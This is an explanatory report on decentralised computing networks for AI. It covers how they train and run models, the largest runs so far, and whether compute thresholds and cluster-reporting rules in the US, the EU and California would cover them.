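# Compute and location reporting for decentralised computing networks: feasibility and privacy

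## What is a decentralised computing network, and what could a government ask it to report?

A decentralised computing network pools computers that belong to many people and uses them for a shared task over the ordinary internet. The computers can be gaming PCs, office machines or a few servers in a garage. Each machine, or each group of machines at one site, is a node of the network. The approach goes back to the 1990s and SETI@home, a search for radio signals from extraterrestrial life. The search used more than 5 million volunteers' computers, according to *GPT home*, a blog post by Gensyn, a start-up that wants to train AI in a similar way.

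Some of these networks now do AI work. Governments that oversee AI tend to do so through large data centres, which are easy to detect and belong to few companies, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out. A network of private machines has neither property. A reporting duty would oblige somebody to tell the authorities which machines take part, where they are and how much computing they do. ("Compute" is the field's usual noun for computing power and for the work that machines do with it.)

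### Chips, training and two measures of compute

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed it to draw the images in video games, but AI models need much the same arithmetic, so the GPU in a gaming PC is similar to the chips in an AI data centre but less powerful. The CPU, the ordinary processor in every computer, is better at varied tasks but does this arithmetic much more slowly.

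An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly correcting it. Inference means using the finished model. *Do we really need big data centers for AI* (2025), from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes how a user's computer usually sends a question to a data centre, where powerful hardware generates the answer and sends it back. EPFL researchers have released software that lets people run freely available models on their own machines instead.

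Inference suits scattered machines better than training does. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data almost instantly, according to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*. During inference, each question to a finished model can go to a different machine. Low-communication training, in which machines work alone for many steps between exchanges of updates, has narrowed the difference.

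Two quantities describe the amount of computing, and people often confuse them. The speed of hardware is a number of operations per second. The size of a job is a total number of operations, which the field counts in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For an example, take the RTX Spark, a chip for home PCs that the company advertises in NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) at 1 petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one such machine at full speed for a day performs

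10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A thousand of these machines together would reach the same total in about 86 seconds. The speed has gone up a thousandfold and the size of the job has stayed the same. (Real machines fall short of their advertised speed. NVIDIA also does not state the number format behind its figure, and chips get through coarse numbers faster than precise ones.)

A compute threshold, the level above which a legal duty applies, can be set on speed or on total operations, and the choice determines who is covered. A speed threshold covers a fast machine even if it stands idle all year, while a threshold on total operations covers a slow network if it runs for long enough. The abbreviation "FLOPS" is ambiguous because writers use it for both quantities. Kryś and colleagues, for example, use it for the speed of a network on one page and for the total operations that went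 into a model on another.

### Three kinds of network

Networks differ in who owns the machines and who assigns the work. The coordinator is the person, company or software that assigns tasks and collects the results.

**Volunteer projects.** People donate spare computing time to a central project, which decides how to use it. The best-known example is Folding@home, which does medical research by simulating how proteins fold and move. Volunteers install a program that receives pieces of a simulation from the project's servers and sends back the results. Kryś and colleagues report that the project had about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak, and that it was the first pool of computers to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. They add that AI workloads are very different, so this speed is not a measure of AI capacity.

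They also calculate that graphics processors supplied around 94 per cent of the speed. On those figures, the average graphics processor contributed roughly 270 times as much as the average ordinary processor. A reporting duty limited to graphics processors would have left out 4.8 million ordinary processors but only about 6 per cent of the computing.

Some volunteer networks run AI models. AI Horde, also known as Stable Horde, sends a user's request for an image or text to a volunteer who has a suitable model on a home machine. CTPwiki's *Stable Horde* compares the result the user sees to that of a commercial chatbot, but without a company's server farm behind it. In late 2026 CrowdGPT set out to train a language model from scratch on volunteers' machines. According to the model card for CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the project released its first model with random parameters, and participants download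 it and train it together. The model has about 657 million parameters, about a fifteenth of the size of models that start-ups had already trained on machines on several continents. (One line of the card gives 502 million, but the layer sizes on the same card add up to the larger number.)

In a **paid marketplace**, a company rents out other people's idle hardware and passes on part of the price. Salad, a firm in Utah, lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics processors active on its network each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. Two newcomers, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Austin, were building similar services in September 2026, both for inference with smaller open models. Far Labs splits a model across several machines and combines their partial outputs into one answer. Both firms isolate the customer's job from the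 rest of the owner's computer and encrypt the traffic. An owner may therefore hold a fragment of a model and have little idea what it is for.

Larger companies have also looked at the idea. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a Microsoft patent on using idle gaming PCs to train AI and possibly rewarding their owners. A patent is far from a working service, but this one covers training, which the two start-ups don't do.

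**Peer-to-peer networks** aim to do without a central organiser. Kryś and colleagues explain that a network can depend on a centre in two ways. All machines may send their updates to a single server that merges them, or an organisation may decide what each machine does and track which ones are working. A pure peer-to-peer network has neither, and its nodes start and coordinate tasks among themselves. A new machine can join without anyone's approval, and other nodes check its work using cryptographic proofs. When a machine fails, the rest carry on, and a replacement can get its instructions from its neighbours.

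The start-up Nous Research goes some way towards full decentralisation with Psyche, its network for training models. In *Democratizing AI*, the company explains that Psyche is coordinated on the Solana blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies, and it advertises the network as "censorship-resistant". As of mid-2025, no training network was fully decentralised, though Kryś and colleagues note that some developers had made this their goal. Most networks that a government would deal with today still have a central coordinator.

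### Distributed and decentralised training

Many writers treat "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms, which causes confusion. "Distributed training" used to mean training on more than one graphics processor, but every large model is now trained that way. Kryś and colleagues propose a sharper usage, in which "distributed" describes training that one organisation directs across several distant sites, and "decentralised" describes training that relies on machines contributed by a community.

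Training runs can be classified by the number of parties involved and the number of places where they keep their hardware. xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 alone but used several sites, which makes the training distributed. INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, is an example of decentralised training because it had many contributors in many places. There is no example yet of many parties training a model with their hardware in one building.

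Their written definition of decentralised training also requires that no central entity coordinates the work. Taken strictly, this would exclude every network, since they report that none had fully eliminated central coordination. Independent ownership of the machines is the more practical test, and they follow it when sorting their examples.

Companies spread training over several sites mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one location; the largest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts. The community projects aim to widen access to AI and to offset the dominance of the largest firms. The important difference for reporting is that a company training across six data centres has a list of their addresses and can hand it over, while a decentralised network may have no complete list of its machines.

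### AI hardware in private homes

Several recent products put AI computing into houses but do not fit neatly into any of these categories, so whether a reporting duty covers them would depend on its wording.

In September 2026 NVIDIA announced Personal AI Router (PAIR), a free tool that finds the compatible computers in a home and shares inference requests among them. According to NVIDIA, more than half of US households have two or more PCs, and much of that capacity sits idle. The machines remain separate and handle tasks in parallel, and prompts and files stay on the home network, according to NVIDIA's FAQ. The tool needs the internet only to download models. A household that uses PAIR runs a small private pool with one owner or one family of owners. The pool is not part of a decentralised computing network, but a law that referred loosely to "pooled computers" would still cover it.

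SPAN, a San Francisco company, is attempting a larger network. Its XFRA system, announced in April (SPAN, 2026), would spread a data centre across cabinets beside houses and small commercial buildings, using electrical capacity that the buildings do not use themselves. Scientific American reports that each cabinet holds 16 NVIDIA server graphics processors and draws about 12.5 kilowatts at full power. The first 100 homes would therefore hold 1,600 processors, and about 8,000 homes would match the power demand of a medium-sized, 100-megawatt data centre. SPAN intends the cabinets mostly for inference and hopes the network will eventually exceed one gigawatt. Komando (2026) reports that about 100 units were in testing at the start of December 2026, all in new homes.

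That article was written to correct a viral claim that NVIDIA pays hosts $22,000 a year. Accounts of what householders do get differ. Komando reports that they pay SPAN a flat fee of about $150 a month for electricity, internet, a smart panel and a backup battery. Scientific American reports that hosts pay a flat fee but also earn compensation that depends on use. SPAN's *What is XFRA* says that compensation is "still in development" and that the price of a new home will include the price of the system. None of these accounts establishes who owns the cabinet, which would have to be clear before a duty could fall on "the owner". If SPAN owns it, the scheme looks like one company's data centre distributed across side yards, whereas if householders own it, the scheme is a decentralised network with a coordinator.

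Some people keep AI hardware at home for their own use. The Information's *GPUs in the Wine Cellar* reports on technology workers who do this. They may have a lot of computing power without being part of any network.

### What a duty could cover, and whom it could address

A government could ask about possession, location or use. These are separate facts, and a person can report one and withhold the others.

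Possession means who holds what type of chip, how many they hold, and since when. It changes when someone buys, sells or scraps a machine. An idle gaming PC counts as much as a busy one.

Location means where the hardware is, which can be reported in more or less detail. The country is enough to tell whether a chip has left a permitted market, but an electricity company would need to know the street. A desktop computer may stay in one place for years while a laptop crosses borders, so a reporting rule would also have to specify how soon an owner must report a move.

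Use means how many operations the hardware performs, over what period, for training or inference, on which model and for which customer. It changes the fastest of the three, since a node may join and leave a network within a single night.

Four parties could receive the request. They are the owner of a machine, the coordinator, the marketplace that brings hosts and customers together, and the chip maker. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a marketplace also assigns the jobs. Each would ordinarily have different facts to hand:

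| Party | Possession | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Full knowledge of own machines | Full knowledge | Often only that the machine is busy |
| Coordinator | Whatever hardware each node declares | Internet address, a rough guide to place | Record of the tasks assigned |
| Marketplace | Host accounts and listed hardware | Payment or contact details | Hours sold, and to which customer |
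| Chip maker | Chips made, and their first buyers | Where the first shipment went | Usually nothing after the sale |

No party in the table can fully report all three facts about a network. The owner can report possession and location better than use, and the reverse is roughly true of the coordinator, so a government that wanted all three would probably have to ask more than one party and match the answers. In a peer-to-peer network, the coordinator may be software with no company behind it.

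### Why a government might want to know

The main reason for reporting comes from rules on powerful AI models. Lawmakers have used the total compute that went into a model as a rough proxy for its capabilities, and attached duties to models above a threshold. A developer who wants to avoid those duties could split a training run into smaller jobs with different providers, so that no single job stands out. This is called compute structuring, and Kryś and colleagues expect newer training methods to make it easier. Detecting it requires combining information from several providers about how their compute is used, because each provider sees only its own part of the run.

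Another reason is that some researchers want governments to keep the ability to halt the training or running of a dangerous model. A data centre has a building and an operator to contact, but a true peer-to-peer network might offer "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", as Kryś and colleagues put it. To halt a model, an official needs to know where the machines are and who controls them, and a yearly total of operations would help little.

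To enforce export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, a government would need to know who has the chips and where they are. It would also need this information to plan for the electricity grid. Utilities count on households drawing power at different times, and Rich Brown, who spent more than 30 years on energy technologies at Berkeley Lab, told Scientific American that home data centres could raise demand during quiet periods and perhaps create new peaks. A grid planner would want to know the address of each home data centre and how many kilowatts it draws, but not which model is running.

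None of this shows that governments should collect the information. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. They see benefits, including a check on the concentration of power and ways to train on private data without it leaving its owner's control. They also think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the leading companies and adequate defences exist. Whether it stays behind depends partly on how much hardware such networks could gather, and in 2025 they called for a precise estimate of the computing power in consumer graphics processors and small clusters.

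## How much AI work can these networks do, and does it weaken rules based on compute?

The largest published training run on a decentralised network used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to produce Covenant-72B, a language model from March 2026. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times more, and the one in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶ FLOP, about 208 times more. Whether the networks can reach these thresholds depends partly on engineering and partly on how many chips their members can contribute.

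### Why training needs fast links

The usual way to speed up training is to give each of many chips a copy of the same model and a different share of the data. In each step, every chip processes a small batch of its data and computes a correction to the model's parameters. The chips then exchange these corrections, average them and apply the average, so all copies stay identical. Each exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has parameters, and no chip can start the next step until the exchange is finished.

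Data centres have special links for this traffic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts their capacity at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Internet connections offer hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years to train in the usual way at 60 Mbit/s, because each of its 235,000 exchanges would last eight days.

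Keeping the copies identical also makes a run fragile, because one failed chip holds up all the others. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B, even though it had full control of its 16,384 chips. A volunteer network has the added problem that its members can switch their machines off whenever they like.

### Training with few exchanges

Low-communication training lets the copies drift apart for a while. Most of the methods now in use build on DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

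1. All participants start the round with the same model.
2. Each one trains its copy alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each one subtracts its finished parameters from the starting ones. The difference is its update.
4. Each one compresses the update and sends it off.
5. Everyone averages the updates, subtracts the average from the starting parameters and so arrives at the same new model. The next round begins there.

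Suppose θ stands for the starting parameters, and θ₁ to θ_R for the parameters that R participants reach on their own. In the version behind Covenant-72B, leaving compression aside, the new model is

θ_new = θ − α × [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_R)] / R,

where α sets how far the model moves. When α is 1, as it was for most of that run, the new model is the plain average of the R copies. The DiLoCo researchers let the copies train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

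Compression further reduces the amount of data sent. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, rounded to 2 bits. Each number sent also needs a 12-bit label for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The participant keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update, so a small but steady change is sent after a few rounds.

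To see what this does to the time, take a model with 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, an uncompressed update is 144 GB. A byte has 8 bits, so a line that carries 100 Mbit/s needs

144 × 10⁹ × 8 / 10⁸ = 11,520 seconds,

or 3.2 hours, to send it. Compressing the update 100-fold leaves 1.44 GB and cuts the time to 115 seconds. In the Covenant run 30 steps took 20 minutes, or 40 seconds a step. On those figures neither rarer exchanges nor compression is enough alone:

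| Method | Computing per round | Sending per round | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, no compression | 40 seconds | 3.2 hours | 0.3% |
| Exchange after every step, 100-fold compression | 40 seconds | 115 seconds | 26% |
| Exchange after 30 steps, no compression | 20 minutes | 3.2 hours | 9% |
| Exchange after 30 steps, 100-fold compression | 20 minutes | 115 seconds | 91% |

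The table counts only one participant's upload, but each participant must also download the others' updates or their average. In the actual run, Lidin and colleagues measured an average of 70 seconds per full exchange, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. (Their 146-fold saving is relative to four-byte numbers, so each update is still about 2 GB. Sending that at their stated upload limit of 110 Mbit/s would take more than two minutes, so the real connections were probably faster.) A later variant, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, which removes much of the remaining wait.

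Training copies of a model separately lowers its quality, and the loss grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network with 10,000 copies would need about six times as many operations as a data centre to train an equally good model, so judging the network's model by its total training FLOP would overestimate its capabilities.

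### The largest runs

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) reproduced DiLoCo with open software and trained a model across two continents, keeping the chips busy 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Later that year Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP on up to 14 machines, each with eight H100 data-centre chips. Only approved participants could join.

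Nous Research followed with Consilience 40B, which Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls the largest distributed pre-training run up to then. Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training. The model's size and the amount of training data imply about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That much computation does not guarantee a capable model. The published model scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

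Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1 per cent on the same test, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama-2-70B, a model of similar size trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024. It also arrived roughly when Clark (2025) had predicted, which was a decentralised training run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant AI announced its model three months after that date.

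Anyone could join the Covenant run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) estimates that renting eight costs about $50 an hour and concludes that almost no one can join. Software tested how much each participant's update improved the model and admitted at most 20 updates per round. On average 16.9 participants contributed to a round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The Covenant run, the largest decentralised run to date, therefore depended on about 160 data-centre chips at a time, held by about 20 parties.

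Several projects have since tried larger models, but with far less training. Cruz's own Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters and ran on 48 rented A100 chips in five US data centres. It stopped after about two days because of cost, having used roughly 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a seven-hundredth of Covenant's total. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans for a far larger model on the part of the Bittensor blockchain network that hosted the Covenant run. The model that has since come out of it, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has only 10 billion parameters. Announcements usually give the number of parameters, but whether a model reaches a compute threshold also depends on how much data it was trained on. Covenant-72B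 still used the most compute of these projects, although its total is an estimate because, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the network could not count exactly how much text its participants had processed.

### Home graphics cards and the problem of memory

With DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Storing 72 billion parameters at two bytes each would fill six high-end gaming graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. Training needs several times more, because the machine also has to store the corrections to the model and running averages of past corrections. The participant with the least memory therefore limits the size of the model, however many participants there are.

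The alternative is to split the model itself. Pluralis Research trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B this way between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues divided its 32 layers into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one stage of four layers. Each batch of text passed through the stages in order, and corrections to the parameters passed back in reverse order. Several machines held copies of each stage, so the run could continue when one dropped out. These copies averaged a random 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps.

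Splitting a model creates new traffic, because each stage must send its intermediate results to the next. For one batch in this model that meant

4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits ≈ 671 Mbit,

or more than three seconds on a 200 Mbit/s line. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Pluralis designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token carry the same information as the 5,120, which brings the transfer down to about 0.03 seconds. Larger models make the problem easier. If the layers become twice as wide, the traffic doubles but the computing quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time on communication.

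The run took 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about half of INTELLECT-1's total. It processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of advertised chip speed as a data-centre setup with H100s. Its error stayed close to that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster.

This is the best evidence so far that consumer cards can train a language model of useful size, though only 55 per cent of the 330 contributed machines had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090). Another 22 per cent had the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest had workstation cards. By late June the L40S was the most common card in the network. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming PC has, which suggests that many of the machines were in server racks. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes its runs as a mix of home cards, cloud machines and small operators on rental marketplaces. The company's own machines handled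 the first and last stages, which made up 30 per cent of the pooled speed, and it kept four more machines in each of the stages between.

Pluralis had plenty of volunteers. It admitted about 60 contributed machines at a time, and requests came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got in. Pluralis-13B, a follow-up in September, was a shorter test of the system.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Participants | Main hardware | Total FLOP | Increase needed to reach 10²⁵ |
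|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines at once | H100 data-centre chips | 6 × 10²² | 167-fold |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 per round, at least 70 in all | B200 data-centre chips | 4.8 × 10²³ | 21-fold |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributed machines at once, 330 in all | Mostly gaming and workstation cards | 3.1 × 10²² | 325-fold |
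| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 48 machines under one organiser | Rented A100 data-centre chips | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 15,000-fold |

### Running models is easier to spread out

Running a finished model does not change its parameters, so the machines have no updates to exchange. When a model is too large for one card, several machines can each hold some of the layers and pass intermediate results along. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, the result for one token is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A 100 Mbit/s line sends that in just over a millisecond, so the delay between distant machines matters more than the capacity of the line. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer network that works this way, runs a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 6 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a chatbot.

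A threshold on training compute does not cover answering users' questions, however large the network becomes. Reinforcement learning, however, is a kind of training that consists largely of running the model. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The machines that write the attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they rarely have to wait for each other. In 2025 Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in that run and reports that writing the attempts used four times as much compute as the training itself.

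### How far could the networks grow?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Leading companies' runs grew about fivefold a year but were still around 1,000 times larger. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years, in 2031.

The 2026 runs have not kept up that pace. Training compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B in about 15 months, or a little over fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the difference matters when setting a threshold. Counting from Covenant-72B, a network would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2027 at Epoch AI's rate and in early 2028 at the slower one.

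These networks would need many more machines to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a practical time. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues published imply that the Covenant network sustained about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, the run would take more than four years. Epoch AI gives 9 × 10¹⁷ for the same network, but at that speed it would have finished training its whole model in six days. To finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 100 days at the same efficiency, a network would need about 2,300 B200 chips, or about 13,000 machines like those in the Pluralis-8B run, counting the organiser's share. Both figures are optimistic, since efficiency falls as the number of model copies grows. Still, the rental marketplace Salad has more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active each day, though many of them may have too little memory or too slow a connection.

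Epoch AI uses two older networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin, to judge how many machines people might contribute. Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. That is similar to the compute behind GPT-4, though speed at simulating proteins does not carry over to AI training. Bitcoin's mining machines cannot train AI models, but they and their buildings are worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So volunteers' spare computing power might get a network past the EU's threshold, but passing California's would probably require paying people enough that they buy hardware for the purpose, as Bitcoin does.

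Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit on these networks, but that they will probably not match the leading companies this decade. It expects them not to trail very far behind, because chips and training methods keep improving for everyone.

### Does this defeat compute thresholds?

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that thresholds would not last. Part of his argument applies even without decentralised networks. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small firms. If lawmakers raise it, they miss capable models, because developers also learn to do more with fewer operations. Decentralised training adds another difficulty because a developer can divide a run among many places. If a know-your-customer rule, which requires a provider to establish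 who its customers are, applies only above a certain amount of compute, developers know how small to keep each part to avoid it.

In 2024 nobody knew whether a training run could span machines with different owners or mix different kinds of chips, and Ball thought it unlikely that training would ever resemble Folding@home. Covenant-72B has since been trained across machines with different owners, and Pluralis-8B on a mix of chips. The point about efficiency has held up, since Covenant-72B does about as well as Llama-2-70B on several tests with a little over half the operations.

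But the argument conflates two kinds of threshold. Splitting a job gets around a limit on what one customer uses at one facility, but not a limit on the total compute used to train a model, because the parts still add up to the same total. A developer who wants to comply can still report that total, so the threshold still applies to decentralised training, and the difficulty is detecting developers who don't report.

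Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on compute governance, say in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the fears are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for the most advanced models, so there are few parties to watch. Secret sites would be expensive and hard to hide, and connecting them would require large, visible fibre-optic works. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, adds in the same article that ordinary internet connections are too slow and unreliable for training such models.

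The argument about fibre no longer applies to thresholds around 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, because the Covenant participants used ordinary internet connections and needed no new cables. The argument about ownership still applies to higher thresholds. No network has come within a factor of 20 of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the one that came closest used chips that few people own. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models much larger runs and finds them technically feasible, but with falling efficiency and steeply rising costs.

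The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because both are mostly discussing distributed training, in which one company uses several data centres. Such a company can easily pass 10²⁶ FLOP, but governments know who it is. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, even these companies will probably build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread single runs over many locations.

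Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce how much they need. The training runs of 2026 support this argument. A network performs extra operations to compensate for its slow connections, so it needs at least as many as a data centre to reach the same quality. Leading companies can also adopt any method that the networks invent. Compute therefore remains a reasonable sign of who can train the most capable models, and export controls on chips remain effective. This argument applies less to models well below the frontier, which a network of 20 participants can now train without anyone's permission.

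Transformer allows for one possible exception, reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between machines. If it became the main part of training, developers would have less need for large sites and fast links. Prime Intellect showed with INTELLECT-2 that hundreds of scattered machines can share this work, but it went back to a centralised cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

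## Do existing reporting rules cover these networks?

The main AI laws with compute thresholds place duties on model developers and do not require anyone to report where the machines are. The closest precedent for such a requirement is Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The order would not have covered a network of home computers, because it applied only to machines in a single data centre with very fast links between them.

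### The American duty to report computing clusters

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require two sets of reports. Companies developing the most powerful models would have to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power, but not its purpose.

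The department could decide for itself what counted as large. Until it did, a set of machines had to meet three tests at once:

- Single site: all the machines stood in one data centre.
- Links: data-centre networking of more than 100 Gbit/s joined them, either directly or through other machines in the set.
- Speed: together they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

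A cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to meet the speed test. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau dropped the single-site test and raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s. It kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but added "without sparsity". (Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and makers often advertise a doubled speed that holds only when half the numbers are zeros.)

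Without the single-site test, officials could have treated several buildings as one cluster if fast enough fibre joined them, which matters for a company that trains one model across several data centres. Dropping the test makes no difference to home computers, because the proposed rule still required "data center networking". Neither the order nor the proposal defines that phrase, but no ordinary household has a 300 Gbit/s connection.

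The bureau also defined "company" to include "any other organized group of persons", whether or not the group sought a profit, so a volunteer computing project could plausibly qualify. But the duty applied only to US citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States and entities organised under US law. A foreign volunteer with a machine abroad had no duty to report, so the reports could never have listed every machine in a worldwide network.

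Anyone covered by the proposal would have had to email the bureau every quarter about clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The question topics listed in the proposal all concern models and their safety and security. The order also required reporting of location, but the proposal doesn't list it, so the bureau would have had to add that question itself.

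The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 firms. This procedure would not scale to households. If 600,000 owners each spent one hour a quarter on it, the total would be 2.4 million hours a year, 480 times the bureau's estimate.

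The proposal was still unfinished when Trump revoked the Biden order it was based on. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists that order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). In another order, Trump told agencies to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes the proposal's fate as uncertain.

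The bureau based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to assess the industries that national defence depends on. The revocation left that power in place, so a later administration could try to revive the duty.

### How would 600,000 gaming cards fare?

Imagine a network made up entirely of gaming cards in private homes. A high-end card such as the RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and without sparsity. To reach the speed threshold, the network would need

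10²⁰ / (1.65 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 606,000 cards.

That is about ten times as many as the rental marketplace Salad has active each day.

| Test | Executive order, 2023 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | 606,000 gaming cards at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | One data centre | No test | Fails the order's test |
| Links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Fails both, at about 0.1 Gbit/s |
| Speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰, without sparsity | Reaches the threshold |

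A very large network could therefore pass the speed test, but a network of home connections would fail the link test. Rahman assumes 100 Mbit/s for a consumer connection, which is 1/1,000 of the order's minimum and 1/3,000 of the proposal's.

The number of cards needed also depends on the number format, which the order did not specify. At the RTX Spark's advertised speed, which is given without a format, 100,000 home PCs would reach the threshold. SPAN's cabinets could reach it with fewer homes, since 8,000 cabinets would have 128,000 processors. If each processor were as fast as an H100, the cabinets could together perform about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. They would still not meet the order's single-site condition, and whether the Commerce proposal would cover them would depend on the connections between them.

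The networks that have trained language models so far are much smaller. Even on Epoch AI's high estimate, the Covenant network had less than 1 per cent of the speed the test required.

The link test made sense when chips without fast connections could not train a large model together. Low-communication training has weakened that reasoning. But deleting the test would not by itself cover home networks, because the reporting duty applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster. Each owner in the imagined network possesses only one card, and the coordinator may possess none.

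### Duties that depend on the model

Coverage under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 depends first on the total computing used to build a model, so a network is not exempt just because its links are slow and its machines are scattered.

| Rule | Training compute | Who has the duty | Report the compute? | Report where the machines are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ FLOP | Provider | On request, with an exemption for open-source models | No |
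| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developer | No | No |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It set 2 August 2026 as the date to start enforcing these duties with fines.

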